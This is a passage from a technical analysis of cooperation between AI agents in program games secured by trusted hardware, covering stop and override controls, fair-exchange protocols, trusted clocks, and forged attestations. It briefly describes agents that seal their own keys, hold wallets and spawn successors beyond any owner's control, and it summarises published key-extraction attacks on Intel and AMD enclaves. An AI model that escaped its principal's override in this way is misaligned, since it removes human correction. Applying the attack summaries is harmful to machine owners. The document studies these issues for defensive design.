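The context also includes whoever runs the system in which the action takes effect. Twitter could have suspended TEE_HEE's account or given it back to the developers on request. Even a blockchain depends on its users to some extent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) recalls that halting The DAO, a rogue program on Ethereum, in 2016 required a contested split of the entire network. That was difficult and very public, so two companies making an ordinary trade can probably assume that nobody would split the network for them. A bank or a website can reverse an action much more easily.

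### Emergency brakes

People who design payment systems for AI agents often want the principal to keep some control. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's wallet should have spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients, emergency revocation, and human approval for large amounts. A principal who fears an agent's mistakes has good reason to want all of these controls, but they differ in how they affect a program game.

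A spending cap fixed before the match does no harm if the other player can read it, since it works like another line of the program. A right to revoke at any moment is an override. If player 1 can cancel its payment after player 2's has gone through, it can get 5, so player 2's program shouldn't cooperate with such a wallet. Human approval has the same effect, because the human makes the final decision after the program has decided.

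Player 1 can keep an emergency stop if using it cancels both players' actions. Both players then get a payoff of 1, so nobody uses it for profit, but Player 1 can still use it to stop a program that has gone wrong.

If an agent has no override, nobody may be able to stop it. Hu and Fangting describe agents that generate and seal their own keys in enclaves, so even the person who deployed them cannot sign for them. In Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, such agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay their running costs, and create successor agents. Hu and Fangting worry that such an agent could keep trading after its owner dies, with nobody accountable for it.

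In a one-shot match, the principal needs to give up control only temporarily. The principal can put just the money for that match into the enclave's account, and the program can return control after a set time, as TEE_HEE did after seven days. The principal must not get the key back before the action has taken effect, so the program needs a clock that its host can't speed up.

### Adding "stop" to the game

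Sole control prevents a principal from acting against its program's output, but the principal can still stop the program from producing any output. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that the host can pause a protected virtual machine, starve it of resources or shut it down at any time. AMD's design does not try to prevent this, because whoever controls the power switch can always stop the machine. Kleen and Reshetova, in *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification*, also put denial-of-service attacks outside the scope of TDX's protections.

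The game should therefore include an extra action for each player, S for "stop". Player i's threat point becomes

wᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies, including S, of i's payoff).

If stopping guarantees player i more than the old threat point did, wᵢ is higher than vᵢ, and outcomes that give i less than wᵢ can no longer be equilibria.

This calculation treats stopping as a choice made in advance. A host can also wait, see how the run develops, and then stop. So there is a further condition at each point t where player i's host could stop:

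i's expected payoff from continuing at t ≥ i's payoff from stopping at t,

given everything the host has learned by then. A program can punish a stop only with actions that it hasn't yet taken. Whether cooperation survives depends on how much of it has already happened when the host stops the run.

### Cooperation delivered one side at a time

Suppose cooperating means sending the other player something useful, and player 2 has to send first. Before anything arrives, each player has the mutual-defection payoff of 1. After player 2's delivery, player 1 has 5 and player 2 has 0. Once player 1's enclave also delivers, each has 3.

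Player 1's host can shut down the enclave as soon as player 2's delivery has arrived, and player 1 then keeps the 5. Player 1's program was the genuine clique program and its quote was valid, but player 2's program has already acted and has nothing left to withhold. Player 2 can foresee this, so it doesn't send anything, and both get 1. Cooperation fails even though the original threat point of 1 is well below the 3 from cooperation, because player 1 can secure 5 once player 2 has delivered.

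If the goods are divisible, the players can reduce this problem by taking turns with small parts. Suppose player 2 has delivered a share x of its goods and player 1 a share y, and payoffs change smoothly between the four corners of the game. Player 1's payoff if the run stops there is

3xy + 5x(1 − y) + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 + 4x − y − xy.

If each player has n equal parts to send and player 2 goes first, player 1 does best to stop just before sending its last part. It then gets 3 + 2/n, which is 3.2 with ten parts and 3.02 with a hundred. In theory, even a gain of 0.02 undoes the plan, because player 2 expects player 1 to keep its last part and so keeps its own, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier part. In practice, a principal might not bother to interrupt its own machine for 0.02, especially if it hopes to trade again. But many things, such as a signature or a password, can't usefully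 be divided.

### Actions that need both signatures

In such cases, it is better to use an action that takes effect only when both enclaves have signed it. For example, a bank or a blockchain could swap two payments if it receives both signatures and otherwise do nothing. If a host stops its enclave before the enclave signs, both players get the default payoff of 1. Letting the enclaves finish gives each player 3, so neither host stops, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium again. This assumes that a stopped run is final under the agreement and that a principal may not relaunch for a better result.

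Accidental failures reduce payoffs only slightly. If honest runs fail with probability f, each player's expected payoff is 3(1 − f) + f = 3 − 2f, which is 2.9 when one run in twenty fails. No program has to determine whether a stop was deliberate.

The default payoff isn't always 1. If player 1 has another customer, stopping might leave it with 2. That raises its threat point to 2, which rules out some lopsided plans. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability q, player 1 expects 3q. So q must now be at least two thirds instead of one third, and the most player 2 can expect falls from 4.33 to 3.67.

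Plans that involve chance can also fail if the hosts learn the programs' actions before the enclaves sign. With the default payoff at 1 again, suppose player 1's program always cooperates and player 2's cooperates half the time, so the expected payoffs are 1.5 and 4. If player 1's host sees that player 2's program has chosen to defect, it stops the run and gets 1 instead of 0. Both players then expect ½·3 + ½·1 = 2. Either player can stop any run that would leave it with 0, so only (3, 3), (1, 1) and mixtures of the two remain. To keep a plan with unequal expected payoffs, both enclaves have to sign before the random draw, when player 1 still expects 1.5 and has no reason to stop.

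The order of the signatures can also matter. If player 2's enclave signs first, player 1 can hold that signature and delay its own. Suppose the trade will be worth either 6 or 0 to player 1, with equal probability, and player 1 gets 1 if there is no trade. If player 1 has to sign at once, it expects 3. If it can wait until it learns the trade's value, it signs only when that value is 6, and expects ½·6 + ½·1 = 3.5, which usually leaves player 2 worse off. The contract should therefore expire soon after the first signature, according to the clock of whoever collects the signatures.

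A joint account needs a deadline for a different reason. If both players deposit money and releasing it requires both signatures, either player can trap both deposits by stopping. Player 1 could then threaten to stop unless player 2 accepts a worse deal than the one they agreed on. An automatic refund after a fixed time removes this threat.

### Fair exchange of information

Requiring two signatures works when a third party can hold back the action until it has both. Information is different, because nobody can take back a secret the other side has learned. Suppose each player has data the other wants. If both learn the other's data, each gets 3. If only one does, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The enclaves can exchange the data over their encrypted channel and compute the results, but each must then give its result to its own host. If player 1 can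 get its result and keep player 2 from getting one, cooperation fails for the same reason as with one-sided deliveries.

Cryptographers call a protocol fair if neither party can learn the output and then abort the run to keep the other from learning it. Pass and colleagues worked out when two parties can achieve fairness for any joint computation.

| Trusted clocks | Fair computation of any function |
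|---|---|
| None | Impossible |
| On both sides | Possible, with up to twice the delay for the honest party |
| On one side only | Impossible |

The impossibility without clocks already holds for a simple task, in which two parties exchange signatures on a contract. Suppose a fair protocol for this existed and player 1 sent its last message. By that point, player 1 has received everything it will ever receive, so it can already produce player 2's signature on the contract. If it stops without sending the last message, fairness requires that player 2 can produce player 1's signature anyway. So the last message wasn't necessary, and the protocol without it is also fair. The same argument removes the message before it, and so on until no messages are left. Two parties who never communicate would then be able to produce each other's signatures, which is impossible if the signatures are secure.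 (The full proof is more delicate, because it has to use something specific to contract signing. Some other functions do have fair protocols.)

### The halving protocol

If both processors have trusted clocks, the enclaves can hold back the results and release them gradually closer together, as in the protocol of Pass and colleagues.

1. Each principal gives its input to its own enclave.
2. The enclaves agree on an encryption key and exchange the inputs. Both can now compute the result, but neither shows it to its host.
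3. Each enclave sets a release time of 2^λ rounds, where λ is a number chosen in advance. Its host will get the result at that time whatever the other side does.
4. In each turn, the enclaves send each other an encrypted acknowledgement. An enclave that receives one halves its own release time.
5. After λ turns, both enclaves have released the result.

With rounds of one second and λ = 20, the release time is initially about 12 days after the start, and ten acknowledgements bring it down to about 17 minutes. Suppose player 1's host accepts the tenth acknowledgement from player 2 but blocks the one its own enclave sends. Player 1's release time is then 17 minutes, while player 2's is still 34 minutes. Player 1 can't widen the gap, because player 2's enclave already has the result and counts down by its own clock. In general, if the party that stops learns the result by round r, the other learns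 it by round 2r.

A player who stops the run early leaves both players with a long wait, and one who stops it late gains only a short lead. With a large λ, a player who stops at the start would have to wait longer than a human lifetime, so the run has in effect failed for both players.

The protocol requires a trusted clock on each side because a player without one doesn't have to wait. Suppose player 2 runs its part as ordinary software. When the program is supposed to wait a million rounds, player 2 can tell it that a million rounds have passed and read the result at once.

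Pass and colleagues use the same method to prove that one clock isn't enough. They remove messages from a supposedly fair contract-signing protocol and track how late the result can arrive. With two clocks, the permitted delay grows with each removal until it is exponentially long, and the argument no longer leads to a contradiction. With one clock, every second removal makes player 2 the party that stops. Player 2 can always finish within the protocol's normal running time, so the permitted delay returns to a modest value and the argument continues until no messages remain. A single clock still makes some tasks possible, such as the fair coin toss.

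### The cost of a doubled delay

Whether a doubled delay is fair enough depends on how the players' payoffs change with time. Suppose the data has a long useful life, and treat the payoffs as rates. Player 1 earns at a rate of 1 while neither side has the other's data, 5 while only player 1 does, and 3 once both do. Future earnings count for less at a constant rate. Let x be the share of the total value that still lies ahead after a wait of r, so that x² lies ahead after 2r. If player 1 stops the protocol when its release time is r, its payoff is

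(1 − x) + 5(x − x²) + 3x² = 1 + 4x − 2x² = 3 − 2(1 − x)².

This is never more than 3, so player 1 doesn't gain by stopping at any point, and cooperation survives.

The margin is small, however. If x is 0.9, player 1 gets 2.98 and player 2 gets (1 − 0.9) + 3·0.81 = 2.53. Player 1 can hurt its opponent while losing very little itself, which would make a threat to stop fairly credible.

More generally, write T for the payoff from being the only one with the data, R for the payoff when both have it and P for the payoff when neither does. If the other side waits g times as long as the player who stops, stopping never pays as long as

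g ≤ (T − P)/(T − R).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is exactly 2, so the halving protocol only just meets the condition. If T were 6, the right-hand side would be about 1.67, and player 1 could get 3.08 by stopping at the right moment.

The enclaves could allow for this by shortening the wait in smaller steps. If each acknowledgement cuts the release time by a tenth, the other side never waits more than 10/9 times as long, and for any T up to 21, neither side gains by stopping. In the example with an initial wait of 12 days, each side would then send about 132 acknowledgements instead of 20, which is still a trivial amount of traffic.

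Smaller steps don't help if the data loses all its value at a fixed moment. Suppose the data concerns a market that closes 25 minutes after the exchange begins, and player 1 stops when its own release time is 17 minutes and player 2's is 34. Player 1 trades on the data but player 2 gets it too late, so the payoffs are 5 and 0. Smaller steps only change the turn at which player 1 has to stop. At some turn the release time still moves from after the market's close to before it, and a player who blocks its acknowledgement at that turn gets its result in time while the other doesn't.

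### A shared ledger instead of clocks

A ledger that both players can read is another way to achieve fairness, and it doesn't require trusted clocks. *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* (Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2023) describes protocols that rely on a "proof of publication", evidence that a blockchain has recorded a particular message. With two players, only one needs an enclave. If player 1 has it, the exchange goes roughly like this.

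1. Both players send their inputs to player 1's enclave, which computes the result and encrypts a copy for player 2.
2. Player 1's host posts the encrypted copy on the blockchain and receives a proof of publication.
3. The enclave checks the proof and only then shows the result to player 1.
4. Player 2 reads the encrypted copy from the blockchain and decrypts it.

If player 1's host stops before it posts the copy, neither player learns anything and both get 1. If it stops afterwards, player 2 can already read the result. Player 1 therefore gains nothing by stopping, even just before a market closes, as long as the blockchain shows new entries to everyone quickly.

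The two players need a ledger that both can use and trust. On a blockchain run by a group of companies, a proof of publication would typically consist of signatures from enough members of the group. A member has some basis for trusting these signatures, but an outsider may have none and may not even have access to the record. Gaddam and colleagues designed protocols for several parties who share no single ledger, provided that each party with an enclave shares a ledger with every other party. Their protocols use a blockchain only when someone misbehaves.

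In earlier work, a player who stops too early pays compensation to the other. In the data exchange, a player gains 2 by stopping early, so a penalty of more than 2 would deter it. But someone has to hold a deposit and decide when to pay it out.

### Clocks on current processors

In 2017, Pass and colleagues cited Intel's SGX as a processor with a trusted clock. But Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) explain in *TriHaRd* that SGX's source of time lies outside what an enclave can trust. On the first generation of SGX, an enclave has to ask ordinary software for the time, and the host can change the answer. On the second generation, the enclave can read the processor's time-stamp counter, but the operating system can change the counter whenever it interrupts the enclave. A host in the halving protocol could move its clock forward by 12 days and get the result immediately, while the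 other side actually waited.

Bettinger and colleagues' own system, TriHaRd, makes this harder for SGX enclaves. Each enclave regularly compares its clock with a remote time server and other enclaves' clocks, and stops giving out the time if the clocks disagree. The design assumes that most hosts are honest, so two rival principals would need at least one additional machine that neither controls.

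Newer designs that protect whole virtual machines do better. On an ordinary virtual machine, the host can scale the counter and add an offset to it. AMD's Secure TSC feature, which Dadhania (2023), in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*, describes, prevents a malicious host from making time run backwards or absurdly fast. The processor still computes

time shown = scale × raw counter + offset,

but Dadhania notes that it now keeps the scale and the offset in encrypted memory that belongs to the virtual machine. Juffinger, Neela and Gruss, in *Not So Secure TSC*, point out that the host still sets the counter's frequency at launch. The program can look up that frequency, so it should convert counts into seconds itself and not assume a standard rate. When they wrote, public cloud companies were still adopting the feature.

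Intel's TDX guarantees that the counter never runs backwards, but not that it matches real time. Kleen and Reshetova recommend combining it with an authenticated time server. They also warn that the host fully controls the timer meant to wake the program at a set time, so a program should read the counter instead of relying on that timer. The operating system inside the virtual machine must also use the right clock. A Linux patch by Christopherson, in *x86/paravirt*, stops protected virtual machines with a trusted counter from using the host's clock. *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, reports that the protected TrustZone area on phones and other devices with Arm processors has its own secure counter and timer. But the survey adds that such solutions include no secure way to synchronise with other clocks, so two machines may still show different times.

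A program can also use a trusted counter to help identify the server it is running on. Juffinger and colleagues used Secure TSC to calculate how long a machine had been switched on. Servers rarely start at exactly the same moment, so two virtual machines whose values agree to within 0.13 seconds are very probably on the same server. Even if quotes are anonymous, player 2's program could recognise player 2's own server by its start time and defect only there, which would defeat a test in a second enclave. So the public wrapper that hides quotes and keys from the decision module should also hide the counter.

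None of these processors can stop a host from pausing its enclave. The counter keeps counting while the host pauses the virtual machine, but the program can do nothing until the host resumes it. This hardly matters for the halving protocol, because a host that pauses its own enclave only delays its own result. A host would gain by making its own clock run fast, but the newer processors prevent that. Player 2's countdown continues as long as player 2 keeps its own machine running. This protection fails if player 2 rents the machine from player 1, or from a company that would pause it for player 1.

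Pausing is a bigger problem for a program that has to act before a deadline. After the program reads the clock and finds that it still has time, the host can pause it before it signs its message, or hold the signed message. The message can then go out an hour later with a valid signature and a time stamp from before the deadline. The receiving enclave therefore has to judge lateness by when the message arrives, using its own clock.

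## False attestations and the stakes an equilibrium can bear

In Tennenholtz's model, the computer runs the same files that it gives the programs to read, so a principal can't show one program and run another. With attestation, that guarantee depends on the secrecy of a signing key inside a processor, which may be in the principal's own building. If player 1 extracts the key, it can sign a quote with the clique program's measurement while its machine runs a program that defects. Player 2's enclave can't distinguish this quote from a genuine one, so it cooperates, and player 1 gets 5 while player 2 gets 0.

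A false signature allows an undetectable deviation, as does a true quote that leaves out some of the code. Principals can fix an incomplete measurement by measuring more, but that doesn't help against a false signature.

### Keys taken from trusted processors

In the autumn of 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that work for anyone with physical access to a server. KU Leuven reports that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham broke the protection of both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV with an attack called Battering RAM, using a device that cost less than €50. WireTap, an attack that cost a group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University about $1,000, extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine in fully trusted status, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Anyone with such a key can sign a quote for any program.

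The Georgia Tech and Purdue group then extended its work to newer servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then forge quotes for both SGX and TDX. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a quote from a different computer while their own workload ran unprotected. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer who builds such systems, extracting a key took under 45 minutes with WireTap and about 15 with TEE.fail.

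On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not the attestation key. That could be enough to cheat in a program game. Player 1 could launch the genuine clique program, obtain a true quote, read the program's temporary private key, and let a different program finish the conversation. Player 1 would have to repeat this in every match, whereas a stolen attestation key keeps working.

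According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM can affect 3rd generation Xeon server processors, and TEE.fail can affect the 4th and 5th generations and Xeon 6. Intel considers all three attacks outside the protection it promises for its products. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation. Intel has indicated that an update can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

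Two attacks from 2026 need only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how researchers at ETH Zurich, with the access of a malicious cloud host, forged AMD attestation reports with a 100% success rate. AMD issued patches for three generations of its server processors. A month later, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. With it, they could forge a valid report for any firmware version.

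A verifier can normally protect itself by accepting only patched firmware, but a Milan owner with the root secret can forge a report that shows the patched version. AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack first requires a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. But the other player can't tell whether a Milan owner has exploited that vulnerability, so the safest policy in a program game is to refuse all reports from that generation.

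Manufacturers design these products for data centres, where they expect someone else to guard the machine, but when two companies play a program game on their own servers, no one else guards the machines.

### Renting a guarded processor

The principals can change this by renting their machines from a cloud company, which then becomes the host in their place. Player 1 would have to get past the company's guards to reach the processor. But player 2 needs evidence that player 1's enclave runs there, and an ordinary quote contains none. For example, Google publishes the firmware that its protected virtual machines use. According to the forum post, anyone can run this firmware in a basement and get a TDX quote that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

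*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing evidence by tying the processor's quote to a second quote from a security chip on the same machine, which the cloud company certifies, so a forger would have to match both. Sakurai's TEE Anchor doesn't need the security chip. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one behind the quote. This adds about 5 milliseconds to each check. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD lets registered cloud companies use attestation keys that show which company the machine belongs to.

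A certificate from the machine's owner is useless in a program game if the owner is the opposing principal, who would willingly certify a machine on its own premises. The certificate has to come from a company with no stake in the game, so two cloud companies playing against each other would have to rent machines from a third.

Each player then has to trust the manufacturer, as before, and also the cloud company's guards, staff and administrators. An administrator could use the software attacks on AMD's processors without opening the server. Governments can also pressure the company. According to the forum post, the United States issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell its customers.

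How much a player can check for itself also varies by provider. When the post appeared, Google provided no signed statement of location for ordinary protected virtual machines, although one was reportedly in development. Microsoft provides one, but its launch measurement covers Microsoft's own software layer, and outsiders can't confirm that the published source code matches what runs. Amazon's Nitro signs everything in a single document that is easy to check, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it offers no protection against an Amazon insider with access to the hardware.

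Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party because it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by tampering with a customer's machine than it could gain. That is plausible for ordinary commercial matches, but less plausible when a government cares about the outcome.

If both principals trust the same cloud company, they could ask it to run both programs, as the computer in Tennenholtz's model does. One reader of the forum post asked whether its advice amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The writer replied that it relies on the companies only for physical custody. With attestation, the cloud company doesn't need to see either program or pass on the result, and the two players can use different companies.

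### How many false quotes a player can tolerate

Suppose player 1 receives a quote for the clique program that is false with probability q, and assume that whoever sends a false quote defects. If player 1 also submits the clique program, it gets 3 when the quote is true and 0 when it is false, which makes 3(1 − q) on average. A program that always defects gets 1 in both cases. Player 1 therefore still prefers the clique program, or is at worst indifferent, as long as

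3(1 − q) ≥ 1,

so q can be as high as two thirds. With one false quote in ten, player 1 expects 2.7.

This tolerance depends on how bad it is to cooperate alone. If that outcome were worth −10 instead of 0, for example because player 1 had handed over a trade secret, the condition would become 3(1 − q) − 10q ≥ 1. Then q could be at most 2/13, or about 15%.

An opponent chooses whether to forge a quote, so q depends on how much forging costs and how much the opponent gains from it. If false quotes were accidents, like hardware faults, even 15% would be a generous allowance.

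### When forging pays

Against a clique program, a forger gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2 per match. A stolen key works in more than one match. If stealing it costs C and the forger can use it in N matches, honesty pays only while

C > 2N.

To compare this with the reported costs, suppose one unit of payoff is worth $100. A forger then gains $200 per match and recovers the $1,000 spent on equipment after five matches. If one unit is worth $1,000, the first match more than covers the equipment. That equipment cost doesn't include a server or the skill to use the equipment, so suppose the full cost is $20,000. A key that works in 1,000 matches then pays for itself unless one unit is worth less than $10. Mutual cooperation gives each player two units more than mutual defection, so under these assumptions the equilibrium can't support matches in which cooperation gains each player $20 or more.

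The limits on q and C are connected. Suppose many principals meet at random, each can forge at an average cost of c = C/N per match, and a share q of them do. An honest principal with the clique program expects 3(1 − q). A forger gets 5 against an honest opponent and 1 against another forger, so it expects

5(1 − q) + q − c = 5 − 4q − c.

Forging and honesty have equal payoffs when q = 2 − c. If fewer principals forge than that, forging has the higher payoff and more principals start forging, but if more do, honesty has the higher payoff.

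| Cost of forging per match | Share of principals who forge | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | None | 3 |
| 1.9 | 10% | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 4/3 | 67% | 1 |
| Below 4/3 | The clique program no longer beats always defecting | 1 |

Principals stop being honest once the cost of forging falls to 2 per match, but the share of false quotes, q, doesn't reach two thirds until the cost falls to 4/3. Between those two costs, submitting the clique program is still better than always defecting, but forgery removes most of the potential gain from cooperation. The cost of forging is therefore the binding condition, and a principal who checks only that q is below two thirds may be in a population where half the quotes are false.

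### Revocation, limits and deposits

Revocation reduces N. If other players stop accepting a stolen key after n matches, forging only has to cost more than 2n. Someone first has to notice the forgery, and the handshake with confirmations, described earlier for proof-based programs, can provide proof. A genuine clique program never signs a defection after confirming the other side's quote, so a forger that does so gives its victim a contradiction that anyone can check. The forger can avoid this by signing "cooperate" and then defecting by hand if its enclave lacks exclusive control of the action.

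Proving the forgery after the first match doesn't limit the forger to one match, because it can play hundreds at the same time. Its gain depends on how many it can finish before the other players learn of the forgery. With one unit worth $100 and a forging cost of $1,000, that number has to stay below five. Sakurai notes that a manufacturer may take time to revoke a key, and that an organisation can withdraw its own certificate faster.

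Revocation also requires knowing which processor the key came from. In Sakurai's scheme, a stolen key remains tied to its processor's identifier, so a forger can't use it to pose as a different machine. Anonymous quotes, which help simulation-based programs, make it harder to exclude a stolen key because they hide the processor's identity. The principals may have to choose between anonymity and revocation, or let a third party check the identifiers and report only whether they are acceptable.

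Players can also agree to accept each key for at most k matches. Forging then has to cost more than 2k per key. Enforcing this limit requires a shared record of each key's use, since each opponent sees only its own matches. The relevant cost is that of each additional key, because a forger that has already bought the equipment needs only another processor and perhaps 15 minutes of work.

A list of approved processors raises that cost. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure places, so that a key from a second-hand server in someone's garage would be rejected. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled who could join or began to do so afterwards.

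Running the same program with several operators can also help, because one honest operator is enough to reveal a mismatch. A clique program could require matching outputs from an Intel machine and an AMD machine in different data centres, so that a forger would need to break both.

Deposits work differently, because they can grow with the number of matches. Suppose each principal deposits d before every match and loses it with probability p if it forges. The gain from forging falls to 2 − pd per match, so the condition becomes

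C > N(2 − pd).

If pd is at least 2, forging is never profitable, however cheap the key is and however often it works. If victims can prove half of all forgeries, a deposit of 4 per match is enough. A single deposit D for each key is weaker because it changes the condition to C + pD > 2N, which still fails when N is large, so it also requires a limit on the number of matches.

If the victim receives the deposit, it also has less to lose. With pd = 2, an honest player expects 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q, which is at least 2. But each player ties up 4 units until the complaint period ends, in a match where cooperation gains it 2. That may be acceptable for small, frequent trades but would be expensive for a large one.

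### A proof that assumes truthful attestation

Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* avoids the question of forgery by explicitly assuming that attestations are truthful. It gives a machine-checked proof about agents that can't read each other's code. Each agent attests "cooperate" or "defect" to a wrapper that binds the agent to what it attested.

The theorem covers the Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is the best outcome for each player but cooperating alone is the worst. A player who expects the other to defect will therefore defect too. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here becomes a Stag Hunt if the payoff for defecting alone is 2 instead of 5. Ondras proved that with the wrapper, attesting "cooperate" is weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than attesting "defect" and sometimes does better. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium that the players can't improve on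 together. The result also holds for any number of players and for games in which their payoffs differ.

A simple wrapper shows why. It cooperates for both players if both attest "cooperate" and otherwise defects for both, just as the payment swap needs both signatures. If the other player attests "cooperate", a player gets 3 by attesting the same and 1 by attesting "defect". If the other attests "defect", the player gets 1 either way. This wrapper would also work for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Ondras's theorem doesn't cover that game.

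The Lean code lets users apply the theorem to a source of attestations only if they prove that the source is truthful. Ondras gives one source that meets this requirement and one that doesn't, which shows that the requirement excludes some sources. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, a paper on the same theorem, describes an automatic check that all 56 declarations in the code use only Lean's standard axioms. The only trust assumption is that an attestation faithfully reflects the player's intent.

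The proof shows that cooperation follows from truthful attestation, with no further assumption hidden in the code. It doesn't show that any processor's attestations are true, and Ondras only sketches how hardware attestation would fit in. A processor whose key has leaked doesn't meet the requirement of truthful attestation. Even a sound processor attests only to the code it launched, so someone still has to show that this code carries out the player's intent.

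The theorem also requires a source that is always truthful. If the other player falsely attests "cooperate" and then defects, attesting "cooperate" gives 0 and attesting "defect" gives 1. Any chance of a false attestation therefore stops "cooperate" from being weakly dominant, though it can still be the better choice on average if that chance is below the same limit of two thirds.

The premise is easier to accept in a Stag Hunt than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A forger in the Stag Hunt above would get 2 from defecting alone instead of 3 from cooperating, so it would lose 1 per match even if the key were free.
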